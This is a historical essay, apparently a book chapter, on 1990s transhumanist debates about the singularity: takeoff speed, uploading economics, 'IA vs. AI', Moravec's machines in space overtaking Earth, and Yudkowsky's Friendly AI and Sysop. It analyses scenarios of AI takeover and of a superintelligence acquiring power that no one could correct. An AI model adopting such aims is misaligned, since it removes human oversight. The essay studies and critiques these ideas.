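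Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, not because the gap in intelligence is so large. Humans can think abstractly, and he argued that any creature with abstract thought and general language can follow an explanation of almost anything, if slowly. He pointed out that even very stupid computer programs can take in most things when given a detailed enough explanation. Individual humans can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another of the 13, argued that people can act as universal computers, able in principle to carry out any computation. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one in the way that a computer with more memory differs from one with less.

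Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, argued that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. He imagined a program so complex that no machine with fewer than a quintillion internal states could produce its output. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through it step by step, but the brain, with only about a hundred trillion synapses, could never represent what the whole program was doing. He called a second barrier "simplicity". Much of human life rests on accidents, he argued, and a superintelligence that started again from nothing would keep none of them.

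Yudkowsky's argument seems right about the details of a superhuman mind, and Hanson's about its general character. For example, a person might understand that such a mind wanted more energy without being able to follow any of its plans.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with a vast unconscious organisation doing most of the thinking, so the creature would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

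The analogy also depends on humans staying as they are. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity is a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent and can see further, so that nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. But he doubted that "horizon" was the right word, because it suggests that the same person persists throughout the change. He wrote that one could call a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, but the change is so great that the description hardly seems to fit.

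### Predicting the result without understanding the mind

Bostrom thought it was a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition of the singularity. In his comment he separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: Verticality (extremely rapid progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He could then accept the first two and still doubt the third. Unpredictability is the claim that knowledge of the period afterwards is impossible. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. This is an objection to the claim's consequences and does not show that it is false. But it does make it inconsistent to call the future unknowable and also recommend a way to prepare for it, as Vinge did when he recommended intelligence amplification.

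Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent ones competed, economic reasoning would explain part of what they did. Above all, they would have the power to make the world fit their values, which would be the ones their creators had given them unless somebody made a serious mistake. He therefore argued that to predict the future, one should ask which values the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is built. He conceded that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, or to imagine living in it.

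The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction does not have to be certain. Nobody knew for sure who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but people could reasonably give Clinton much better odds than Dole. Calling the future wholly unpredictable means that nobody has grounds for thinking one possibility likelier than another, a claim he found ridiculous.

Although Yudkowsky defended the barriers to understanding, he thought the fate of humans might be among the simpler things about a superintelligence. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky reduced it to three questions: whether superintelligences would still need resources such as atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. The answers combine like this:

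- If they need resources and do not value humans, humans die.
- If they need resources and do value humans, humans are upgraded or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient.
- If they value humans and would use force, humans become superintelligences.
- If they value humans and would not use force, humans live on in a simulated world until they "grow up".
- If they neither need resources nor value humans, they probably give humans all the computing capacity they want, or leave them alone.

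The cases overlap a little but cover every outcome except replacement, which also depends on whether an observer approves of what comes after humans. Yudkowsky's list requires only answers to three yes-or-no questions, not insight into how a superintelligence thinks. He said he had no idea what the answers were. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and the arguments changed every month.

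Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about whether people could settle a superintelligence's goals in advance. Yudkowsky then believed that moral questions have true answers, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discard any arbitrary goal its programmers had given it. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to expect a machine to abandon its goals for worthier ones because it was intelligent. If Bostrom was right, the fate of humans depends on what people build, so predicting it partly requires predicting what they will choose to build.

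### The economic case for a slower change

More and Hanson did not expect the sudden break that was supposed to make the future unpredictable. More had no doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that the world already contains plenty of human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. An AI that merely thought faster would still have to wait for experimental results, and humans can match some of its speed by dividing the work.

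Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that a human-level AI would also have abilities that humans lack, above all the ability to read and rewrite its own program. It could run Good's feedback loop on its own code, and the process would take off as long as successive gains did not shrink. He granted that humans all have roughly the same intelligence, which might indicate a bottleneck for minds in general, and he said several times that More could be right. But he guessed that an AI would stall somewhere below the human level and then quickly surpass it.

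More also doubted that a superintelligence could change the world within days or weeks of being created. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the productivity gains became apparent. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligences joined the existing economy and gradually sped it up. But he allowed that change could come faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first, since a superintelligence with its own means of production would need much less help.

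Hanson's objection concerned growth rates. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had imagined computers as capable as human researchers that take two years to double their own speed. Once they run twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which computing power is infinite. Hanson replied that the number of people doing such research had grown over half a century without shortening the doubling time in proportion. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so the task gets harder as they get better at it. Greater intelligence, he argued, would lower the cost of some kinds of production and raise the world's output once, but would not permanently speed up its growth. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it ignored nanotechnology and improvements in the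 quality of thought.

Hanson did expect the future to differ from the present. That June, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had distinguished two modes of economic growth: the familiar slow mode, in which human impatience limits the rate of return on investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, and that a new technology could bring it sooner only if it greatly improved the return on even the worst project people expected to invest in. In a later article on the economics of the singularity, Hanson expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, although the draft he had sent the editors was more cautious. Vinge praised the article for its insights and for avoiding "much of the distracting weirdness".

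Vinge hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer, but he considered a very fast one the most probable. The economic case is weaker because it depends so heavily on the superintelligence needing other people. Even if More was right about the speed, a gradual change could still end badly for humans, though it would give them time to see where things were going and some reason to trust ordinary economics along the way.

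### Which outcomes each meaning allows

Describing an outcome takes less knowledge than forecasting it. A person can describe extinction or coexistence without knowing anything about superhuman minds, because both depend on whether unmodified humans are still alive. But whether a result counts as replacement or enhancement depends on what the greater mind is like.

Under the strong event horizon claim, people can name extinction and coexistence as possible outcomes but cannot give odds for them. They also cannot tell whether a successor would deserve humanity's place. Nor can they tell whether an enhanced person would remain the same person, as a child does in growing up, or keep as little of their former self as an adult keeps of the embryo. Under the milder claim that Vinge defended in 1998, people can describe all four outcomes and argue about which is most likely.

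Accelerating change is also compatible with all four outcomes. It fits enhancement most easily, because it extrapolates from technologies that people adopted for their own use, but the curves would look the same if the machines later killed the people who used them.

In an intelligence explosion, each outcome depends on which mind improves itself first and what it wants. If the explosion is fast, unmodified humans survive only if that mind wants them to or has no use for what they need, and other people can become superintelligent only if it lets them. If the change is as slow as More and Hanson expected, humans and greater minds will live and trade together at least for a while, so coexistence is the easiest of the four outcomes to forecast for the early years.

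## Enhancement: humans themselves become the greater intelligence

If the fate of humans depends on which mind improves itself first, one way to protect them is to make sure that mind is human. The enhancement position can be a prediction that the first superintelligences will be enhanced humans or a recommendation that they should be, and a person can hold the second without the first. The pseudonymous den Otter, the most persistent advocate of enhancement on the Extropians list in 1999, admitted in a reply to Yudkowsky that the odds then favoured AI. He and others wanted to take part in the change themselves. More wrote that, unlike Moravec, he had no interest in giving way to something better: "I want to *become* something better."

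Enhancement differs from replacement because particular people who were alive before superintelligence still exist afterwards, as the greater minds. They need not keep a human body, or even a brain.

### Amplifying the brain or leaving it behind

Transhumanists sometimes used "intelligence amplification" to mean much more than drugs and implants. The Transhuman Page's *Intelligence Amplification* section also lists uploading, mnemonics and efficient thinking. In his talk *Amplifying Cognition*, Sandberg sorted such methods by whether they are inside or outside the head and whether they are hardware or software, though he did not think the borders were sharp. Study skills, for example, are internal software, and paper is external hardware.

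For superintelligence, the important distinction is between amplifying a living brain and uploading. An amplified person still thinks largely with neurons, which limits her speed, and nobody can copy her, but an upload has neither limit.

Yudkowsky insisted on distinguishing amplification from uploading, because he was enthusiastic about amplification and thought uploading would come too late to matter. By amplification he mostly meant "neurohacking", which he described as neurosurgery that reallocates neurons from one ability to another. Surgeons would adapt the stimulation devices used for epilepsy to constantly stimulate the favoured abilities. Yudkowsky (1999), in *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)*, called this probably the easiest singularity project in strictly technological terms. He wrote that it would cost a few million dollars if the organisers were willing to "take casualties", but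 that it was thoroughly illegal. He regarded himself as a natural example of the result, and offered his genes and brain scans to anyone who would try it, including people whose ethics he strongly disagreed with.

Others disagreed about how hard amplification would be. Eugene Leitl expected anything beyond wearable computers to be very difficult. Robert Bradbury replied that researchers had just made mice more intelligent by changing a gene, and that brain implants already worked and mainly needed more bandwidth.

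Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, argued that even successful amplification would not let humans keep up with machines. Neurons switch less than a thousand times per second, and he doubted that anyone could speed them up to the billions per second of electronic components. Protein also tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and is sensitive to radiation. A genetically engineered superhuman would therefore be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He concluded that people who wanted to keep up would have to move their minds out of their brains.

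The two forms can also be stages of one process. Billy Brown advised people to begin with neural interfaces. He expected that by the time a complete upload was possible, many people would already be running mostly in software, with the brain as one of several specialised devices. Den Otter replied to Brown's message in full agreement.

### Why human motives might matter

The argument for putting enhancement before AI has four steps:

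1. A superintelligence will be able to do as it likes with everyone less capable.
2. What it likes will depend on the motives it started with.
3. An enhanced human starts with human motives, which usually include some concern for other people. A built AI need not have any.
4. People will therefore be safer if the first superintelligences are enhanced humans, and should hold AI back until then.

Neither of the best-known advocates in 1999 relied on all of this. Den Otter did not believe that human kindness would last. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted and answered, Den Otter wrote that evolution had produced altruism and honour because "tribal monkey-men" were weak and had to cooperate, and that any rational superintelligence would discard these traits. He wanted to become a superintelligence himself because he thought that was the only way to be safe from one.

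In More's view, cooperation would continue to benefit even superintelligences, so they would not necessarily want to destroy anybody. But some might, and he agreed with den Otter that it made sense to face them from a position of strength. This argument is based on the balance of power, so it would hold even if the enhanced humans were not especially kind.

There are thus two arguments for enhancement. The public one, that everyone will be safer, depends on the motives of the people who are enhanced. The private one, that I will be safer if I am among them, depends on whether the enhanced person is really me.

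The public argument also depends on human motives remaining safe when combined with much greater intelligence. Vinge had doubted this in 1993, when he warned of a sinister elite. Sandberg observed that designing a clever computer virus takes some intelligence but is not usually wise, and he suggested that transhumanists should also work on "Wisdom Amplification". If he was right, a person could keep every human motive and still become more dangerous with each increase in intelligence.

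### Moving a mind piece by piece

The private argument fails if uploading kills the patient and creates somebody else. Moravec described an operation in which the patient stays awake throughout, which makes this hard to believe.

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand maps the first few millimetres and records the signals passing between the neurons.
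2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, runs it on a computer beside the table, and adjusts it until its signals almost perfectly match those of the tissue.
3. The patient receives a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the layer and send the program's output to the rest of her brain instead. She presses and releases it until she is satisfied that she feels no difference.
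4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue, and moves on to the one below.
5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens her eyes in a new body.

Extropians came to call this the Moravec procedure. Joe Strout's short account, *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, describes the same sequence but gives the surgeon billions of nanometre-scale fingers.

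The operation is persuasive because there is no obvious moment at which the patient dies. Losing one thin layer of brain, with a working substitute already in place, seems no worse than receiving an artificial organ. If she survives the first step, it is hard to see why she would not survive the next, and so on until none of the brain is left.

The button can show that the patient's behaviour is unchanged, but it can't show that the program is conscious. The surgeon has adjusted the program so that the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient will say she feels no difference whether or not anything has been lost. Towards the end of the operation, the program itself is producing nearly all of her answers.

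A different objection is that a copy is not the original. Suppose a machine scans the whole brain at once and builds a new mind from the scan. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec called it an understandable misconception to think that the real person remains in the old body. In his view, people make this mistake because they associate a person's identity with one irreplaceable piece of meat. But if the scan does no harm, two people wake up. The one in the old body remembers the same life and has the same plans as the copy, and will not agree to die just because the copy exists.

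Moravec accepted that there could be "two or more thinking, feeling versions of you". His view is consistent, but it means giving up the ordinary assumption that at most one future person can be me. Someone who keeps that assumption may still prefer the gradual operation, as den Otter did. Den Otter rejected scanning as "utterly useless from the individual's point of view" because he thought the conscious self needs continuity.

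It is doubtful that a gradual operation provides this continuity. If the surgeon kept the removed layers alive and afterwards put them back together in another skull, the reassembled brain would wake up believing that it was the patient, and it would be made of all her original cells. The gradual operation would then have produced two candidates for the original patient, as the scan did. Den Otter could reply that the reassembled brain is not the patient because her consciousness flowed without a break into the computer, but that is the claim in dispute.

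John Filiss, a hostile critic from outside the movement, argued in *Uploading* that the procedure destroys an individual and replaces him with a reasonable facsimile. He thought it might be the most perfect way of wiping out humanity that anyone had devised, even if unintentionally. If he was right, humanity would go extinct once everyone had chosen to upload, and the copies left behind would deny that anything had happened.

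The objection does not affect the public argument. A perfect copy of a kind person would be as kind as the original, so the neighbours would be equally safe with either.

Moravec's account of life after uploading raises more problems for both arguments, because it suggests that someone who survives the process may not remain the same person for long. He promised a process "without loss of personal identity", but he expected the uploaded mind to start changing itself soon afterwards. A mind running a thousand times faster would have to delay boredom and enlarge its memory. It would also exchange skills and memories with other minds, until it remembered mostly other people's experiences. Moravec wrote that concepts of life, death and identity would then lose their present meaning.

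### If uploads come first

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what uploads would do to the economy and said little about whether an upload is the same person as the original. He noted that some people would doubt that an upload felt anything, but that it would act as if it did and many would believe it.

During nine years of AI research, he had formed the impression that AI might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Uploading might be easier, he thought, because engineers with good models of the brain's smallest units could move a mind to a computer without understanding how the whole works, as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. He thought the most dramatic consequences would come from uploads' ability to copy themselves.

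Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that their clients will spend the same total, $1 billion, whatever the price. One lawyer uploads, and each copy of her needs $10,000 a year: $6,000 to repay the loan that bought her artificial brain and body, $1,000 for power and repairs, and $3,000 for whatever else she needs to find life worth living.

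As long as lawyers earn more than $10,000, she will agree to another copy and somebody will lend the money for it. The copies don't have to grow up or go to law school. If their number doubles every month, it passes 100,000 in the seventeenth month. The clients' billion dollars then comes to $10,000 per lawyer, and copying stops. There are now about ten times as many contract lawyers as before, and nearly all of them are copies of her. The human lawyers have found other work or accepted a tenth of their former pay.

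One willing lawyer is enough, even if most other uploads refuse to copy themselves. If a second uploaded lawyer can live on $8,000, her copies will undercut the first woman's until 125,000 copies of her fill the market. Hanson expected the same in many trades, though he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers because the first uploads would have poor bodies. Later uploads might do well with very small bodies. He calculated that a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than a human one, and that billions of such people could live in a single high-rise.

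How people who do not upload fare depends on what they own. Suppose the average person receives 70 units a year in wages and 30 from property. Uploads then increase the number of workers fortyfold and output fourfold, while wages remain 70% of output. For each original person, wages now total 280, or 7 per worker, and property earns 120. Suppose also that 80 of the 280 goes to investors as profit on their loans to uploads.

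| | Before uploads | After uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Owns an average share of everything, and stops working | 100 | 200 |
| Owns a tenth of an average share, and keeps working | 73 | 27 |
| Owns nothing, and keeps working | 70 | 7 |

In this example, anyone with less than about two-fifths of the average holding ends up poorer, and those who own nothing may not survive.

Hanson claimed that total wealth would rise, so it would be possible to make almost everyone better off. He advised readers to diversify, if possible by selling part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If voters demanded action, he thought politicians should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than forbid copying. He admitted in a note that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains.

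He thought delay would make things worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first uploads would run faster and multiply more quickly when they arrived. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job.

All this depends on the uploads continuing to pay their debts to people who are slower and far fewer. Hanson compared the danger of a revolt to the danger that short people will kill all the tall people tonight. He argued that short people don't do this because they have tall friends and know that some other group might be next. He concluded that the best protection was to let uploads live and work among ordinary people, and not to treat them as property. The comparison is not very convincing, because a million copies of one woman might be able to coordinate better than short people can, and Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal.

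Hanson's article also bears on whether uploads would keep human motives. Every upload in it starts with them, but lenders prefer people who will work for little and repay reliably, so copies of those people make up more and more of the population. Hanson expected the successful uploads to value life even when it was hard, to spend nothing on frills that did not make them more productive, and to have no children. A copy that ran out of money and faced deletion might consider this no worse than forgetting a party because she had been drunk. Each of these attitudes can be found in some human, but hardly anyone has all of them, and a population of people who did would seem strange to the rest of us.

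### "IA vs. AI"

In 1999, members of the Extropians list argued about whether anyone should wait for uploading. On 22 July, den Otter criticised Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI (an AI that could improve itself into a superintelligence) and hope that it would be benevolent, calling this "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He thought it would be better, though "still far from ideal", to concentrate on uploading and then upload everyone involved in the project simultaneously, so that nobody would get ahead.

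The next day, Paul Hughes (1999) agreed in *IA vs. AI*. He wrote that he had promoted amplification all along, and that this issue had alienated him from the official extropian and transhumanist movements more than any other. He had little use for Moravec, Minsky and the other AI researchers whom most people on the list seemed to worship.

Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost the same words about attempts to slow the singularity down. He expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, and uploading in 2040, though not for the average person until 2060. Den Otter would therefore have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter replied that only a limited group had to upload together, and could do so as soon as the technology existed. That reduced the delay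 to 25 years for the war and 20 for the AI, and he considered this very hard but feasible.

Yudkowsky argued for haste because he feared a nanotechnological war. He said nuclear weapons had not destroyed civilisation because only two countries had enough of them to damage the planet, and both had built up gradually, so either could answer an attack with roughly equal force. If another country tried to build a full arsenal, the rest of the world would notice before it was finished. Nanotechnological weapons would copy themselves, so one person in a laboratory might build a complete arsenal in hours. Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30% in a March 1999 message that den Otter quoted. Den Otter replied that people might escape a nanotechnological disaster by moving into space, while a malevolent AI would kill everybody. He therefore thought some extra risk of war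 was acceptable to avoid the AI.

Neither had much evidence about how likely such a war was. 2015 passed without the weapons Yudkowsky feared, so his main reason for hurrying was wrong at least about the timing. His dates for AI and uploading could be wrong by just as much, but his strategy depended on which came first. In another message, Yudkowsky wrote that if uploading were likely to come before AI, he would be "a big uploading fan".

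He also thought the first uploads would be "suicide volunteers", because a rough and destructive scan would probably be possible before a safe one. Even after a perfect scan, the upload would still have to make itself superintelligent, and human minds did not evolve to tolerate changes in their architecture. He expected insanity to be a far greater danger for an upload than for a well-designed AI, and wrote that even from a selfish standpoint he would rather trust an AI than himself.

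Den Otter proposed to reduce the risk by testing uploading first on animals and then on people who did not understand its full potential, such as keen computer gamers. After uploading, he would run slow copies of himself, try out changes on them, and then merge with them or terminate them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. The question was awkward for den Otter, who had rejected copying as a way to survive but was willing to create copies of himself and kill them.

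Yudkowsky gave den Otter at most a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10% even on an extremely pessimistic view, and concluded that it was ten times better to work on AI. Hughes accepted the figures for uploading but asked why anyone should expect a super-AI to be benevolent, and said he would remain unconvinced until he had an answer. Two days later, Yudkowsky told den Otter that his own estimate of the chance of benevolence was 50%, and compared it to flipping a coin.

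Yudkowsky's calculation is unfair to uploading because he counts den Otter as lost unless he is one of the first six uploads, which is true only if those six are hostile or indifferent to everyone else. Yudkowsky included a chance that the AI would be kind but no chance that the uploads would be, even though he had told den Otter that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to be in the second wave. Den Otter had little basis for objecting, because he expected uploads to be selfish, but someone who accepted the public argument for enhancement could reject the comparison altogether.

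Yudkowsky also judged the outcomes by a different standard. He said openly that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. He argued that AI was humanity's best chance, but he would have kept building it even if it were not, provided he thought doing so was right.

### One upload far ahead

Den Otter insisted on simultaneous uploading because he did not trust anyone to go first. In March 1999, he had written that a rational person would delay the singularity at almost any cost until he could transcend himself. Michael Lorrey replied that this was impractical because the first uploads would be expensive and somebody had to go first. If everyone tried to stop others from going first, nobody would ever upload, so the question was whom to trust. Yudkowsky answered that he would not trust a human, because he knew how the human motivational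 system worked.

A short lead could be enough for one upload to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky had pointed out that June that whoever uploads the first human has a singularity "on a silver platter", because "you just speed up the uploadee". At Moravec's thousandfold speed, an upload with a one-month lead would have lived for 83 years before the next person was uploaded, and could have spent them redesigning itself. Den Otter hoped that AIs without consciousness might keep a group of uploads roughly level with each other, but he conceded that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself".

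Human motives, even if they lasted, would give others little protection from an upload far ahead of everyone. People behave well partly because they need others, and because others can resist or punish them. Such an upload would have no such reason, and many tyrants have had ordinary human motives. More answered that the upload would still benefit from trade. He compared den Otter's fear of rivals to wanting to keep children ignorant so that they would not grow up to compete with their parents, and said he would welcome a richer Africa for the ideas and goods it would produce. Den Otter replied that a superintelligence could build more computing power whenever it needed help, so it would gain nothing from having peers and might lose resources or even its life to them. More's reasoning is sound for the slow economic change he expected, but it is much less reassuring about a single mind that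 can make whatever it would otherwise buy.

The motives may not last either, as Moravec's account of self-editing suggests. This did not worry Den Otter. He had changed greatly since childhood and still considered himself the same person, so he would accept almost any change of personality if he remained conscious and reasonably in control. Remaining the same person might satisfy the upload, but those around it care about its character.

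He argued to them that if uploads kept their personalities, the altruistic ones would protect everyone else, and if uploads changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. The first half of this argument requires several uploads of about equal power, at least one of them an altruist, so it fails if one upload gets far ahead. The second half assumes that an AI would be no kinder than an upload that had lost its character, which Yudkowsky denied.

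Enhancement is safest when many people improve gradually and none gets far ahead of the others, as Brown's neural interfaces might allow. Human motives would then have a good chance of lasting, and so would the need for other people, which helps keep those motives decent. But this is also the slowest route, and in the meantime someone else could build an AI, or upload one person and run the upload faster.

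## Coexistence: unenhanced humans living beside superintelligence

Whichever mind becomes superintelligent first, most people alive at the time will not be superintelligent, and some will want to stay that way. In coexistence, recognisable humans survive but are no longer the most capable beings. They may still improve themselves to some extent. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) would have let people on Earth perfect their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". They would still live beside minds far greater than their own. An upload who redesigned herself into one of those minds would belong under enhancement instead. Both outcomes can occur in the same future if some people upload and others decline.

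### Vinge's comparison with animals

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that the singularity could lead to humanity's physical extinction, but that other outcomes might be more frightening. As an analogy, he pointed to the different ways people relate to animals. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

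He considered some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. But he expected a posthuman world to have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, running devices or serving as components of larger minds. Some might only process signals, and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very human-like, but so dedicated to one task that they would be put in a mental hospital today. Even if none of them were flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

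That future resembles the way people bred sheepdogs from wolves. It counts as coexistence only if ordinary people survive alongside the servants.

The comparison shows that the weaker party depends on the stronger. People pamper cats, farm chickens, protect whales and poison rats, depending on what they want from each animal and whether it is in their way, and the animals have no part in the decision. But the comparison doesn't show that superintelligences would treat humans badly, because they need not share the appetites of a species that evolved eating other animals. Humans can also talk and make agreements. Most importantly, people may be able to decide what the first superintelligence wants, whereas animals had no part in designing humans. Vinge similarly wrote that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

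Vinge also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, though he could not find where Good had published it. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it. People often benefit from following the ordinary golden rule because the other person can return the favour. An inferior usually can't, and a superior has no obvious reason to care how someone treated those below them. Vinge suggested only that if humans managed to follow the rule, this might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is in our universe. The way humans treat chickens suggests it is not very plausible.

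### Separation: Earth for humans, space for machines

One way for humans to survive beside stronger beings is for the two to live in different places. Moravec expected robots to match human reasoning between 2030 and 2040, and robot-run companies to do nearly all productive work by about 2050. The companies would move to cheap sites that people find too hot, poisonous or remote, and eventually into space.

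Under Moravec's plan, people who wanted to exceed human limits would have to leave Earth too. He planned to build laws into the robots, but nobody could build them into a biological human. A person who converted into a robot that could keep extending itself might become very dangerous. Such people might "routinely trample the planet", whether they meant to or not. If governments simply banned conversion, Moravec expected some people to do it in secret, and he foresaw ugly confrontations when the authorities found out.

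Moravec therefore proposed an escape clause. Anyone could convert by renouncing their legal standing as a human, which meant giving up police protection, a subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might let an emigrant leave one copy at home, psychologically modified to prefer staying. Moravec called the emigrants "Exes" and imagined some of them in bodies like giant robotic bushes, according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*.

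At first both sides would have reason to keep to this arrangement, since the emigrants would get room and freedom and the people on Earth would get safety. But growth would be fastest where nobody was in control. Moravec recognised that activity in the solar system might threaten Earth, and suggested that the law-abiding robots there could defend it.

Two years later, Moravec explained why this would probably fail. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's interview with him for *Wired*, he gave the example of a company that goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would compete for matter and sunlight, and would soon outstrip the tamer machines on Earth. Once they had used up the resources nearby, they would want Earth as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions,"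 Moravec said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants.

Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropians list that the separation Moravec described would be stable only temporarily, with the AIs leaving Earth alone while their own skills matured. He contrasted this with the view of Hugo de Garis, who was trying to evolve an artificial brain on programmable chips. De Garis predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build superintelligent machines, and "Terrans", who oppose it. The Cosmists would escape into space to do their work, the Terrans would follow, intending to destroy them, and the Cosmists would have to arm themselves as quickly as possible.

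Moravec predicts that the machines will eventually end the peace, and de Garis predicts that humans will prevent it from starting. Believing either prediction makes the other more likely to come true. If people on Earth believe the machines will return for the planet, their best chance to stop them is at the start, when the machines are weakest. If the emigrants expect an attack, they have less reason to leave Earth alone later.

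Distance therefore protects humans only while the machines have enough resources elsewhere. A civilisation that had stopped growing could easily spare Earth, which is a very small part of the solar system. But in Moravec's scenario, any machine that stopped growing would lose its resources to those that kept growing. To keep Earth safe, somebody would have to limit the competition in space.

### Guardianship: Friendly AI and the Sysop

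Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave the job of protecting humans to a single superintelligence. A "Friendly AI" would benefit humans and not harm them, however far it improved itself. He ruled out any design that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought such methods would fail in the long run. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so humans would be safe only if it wanted them to be. In one short summary, he described its aims as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" lets unenhanced people keep their frailties if they choose to.

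He expected the first successful Friendly AI to act as a "Transition Guide", which would decide how to use its power and how much of the future, if any, to determine. He thought it would probably turn itself into the Sysop, an operating system underlying everything that happens in the solar system.

Yudkowsky's reasons came from thinking about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises and a few biological humans remain on Earth. He complained that Egan never explained why they were all at peace. If each new superintelligence founds its own polis, and attack is easier than defence, sooner or later one of the founders will be an aggressor. As an invented example, if each founder has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 63% after a hundred foundings and over 99% after five hundred.

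If defence is easier than attack, the polises are safe from one another, but their rulers could still abuse the inhabitants. Somebody could create trillions of people to torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. A single guardian underneath all the polises would prevent both attacks between polises and abuse within them.

Yudkowsky thought the guardian could be unobtrusive. A person who hated interference might do whatever she liked with the matter she owned, and notice the guardian only if she tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. He admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy.

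In his version, the AI would first develop nanotechnology by the quickest route. Then it would become the Sysop, send microscopic machines across the Earth, and offer everyone a choice. People could upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, stay behind on "Old Earth", or stay for a while to think about it.

Yudkowsky called people who remained unenhanced "pedestrians", a term he credited to someone known as Debbie the Roboteer. In his analogy, pedestrians are slow and get rained on while sensible people travel by car, but they have rights, and "you can't just run them over". He thought it would be fair to leave them the planet if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the solar system's mass. Earth contains about three millionths of that mass, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

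Old Earth would still be under the Sysop's jurisdiction. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence there, unobtrusive if possible, to stop anyone from assimilating the other refugees or building an AI at home to torment it. He was also unsure that such a refuge would exist, since there would be one only if people wanted it.

Only the Sysop's own goals would maintain the arrangement. Yudkowsky thought the Sysop should acquire as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. He argued that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that there is no reason to expect the same tendency in minds in general. But a mind without that tendency would not necessarily be kind. Its programmers could have given it the wrong goals by mistake, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it once it was in charge.

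Yudkowsky knew that many people would object to depending on a single entity, or would say that none can be trusted with so much power. He treated these objections as factual claims. If they were true, he argued, a Friendly AI would discover this and set up several independent civilisations instead, so the programmers did not have to decide. This reply works only for people who already accept that the AI will be Friendly, because anyone who doubts that has no reason to rely on the AI's judgement about whether to trust it.

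### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed a new account of what a Friendly AI should do. It begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew the facts.

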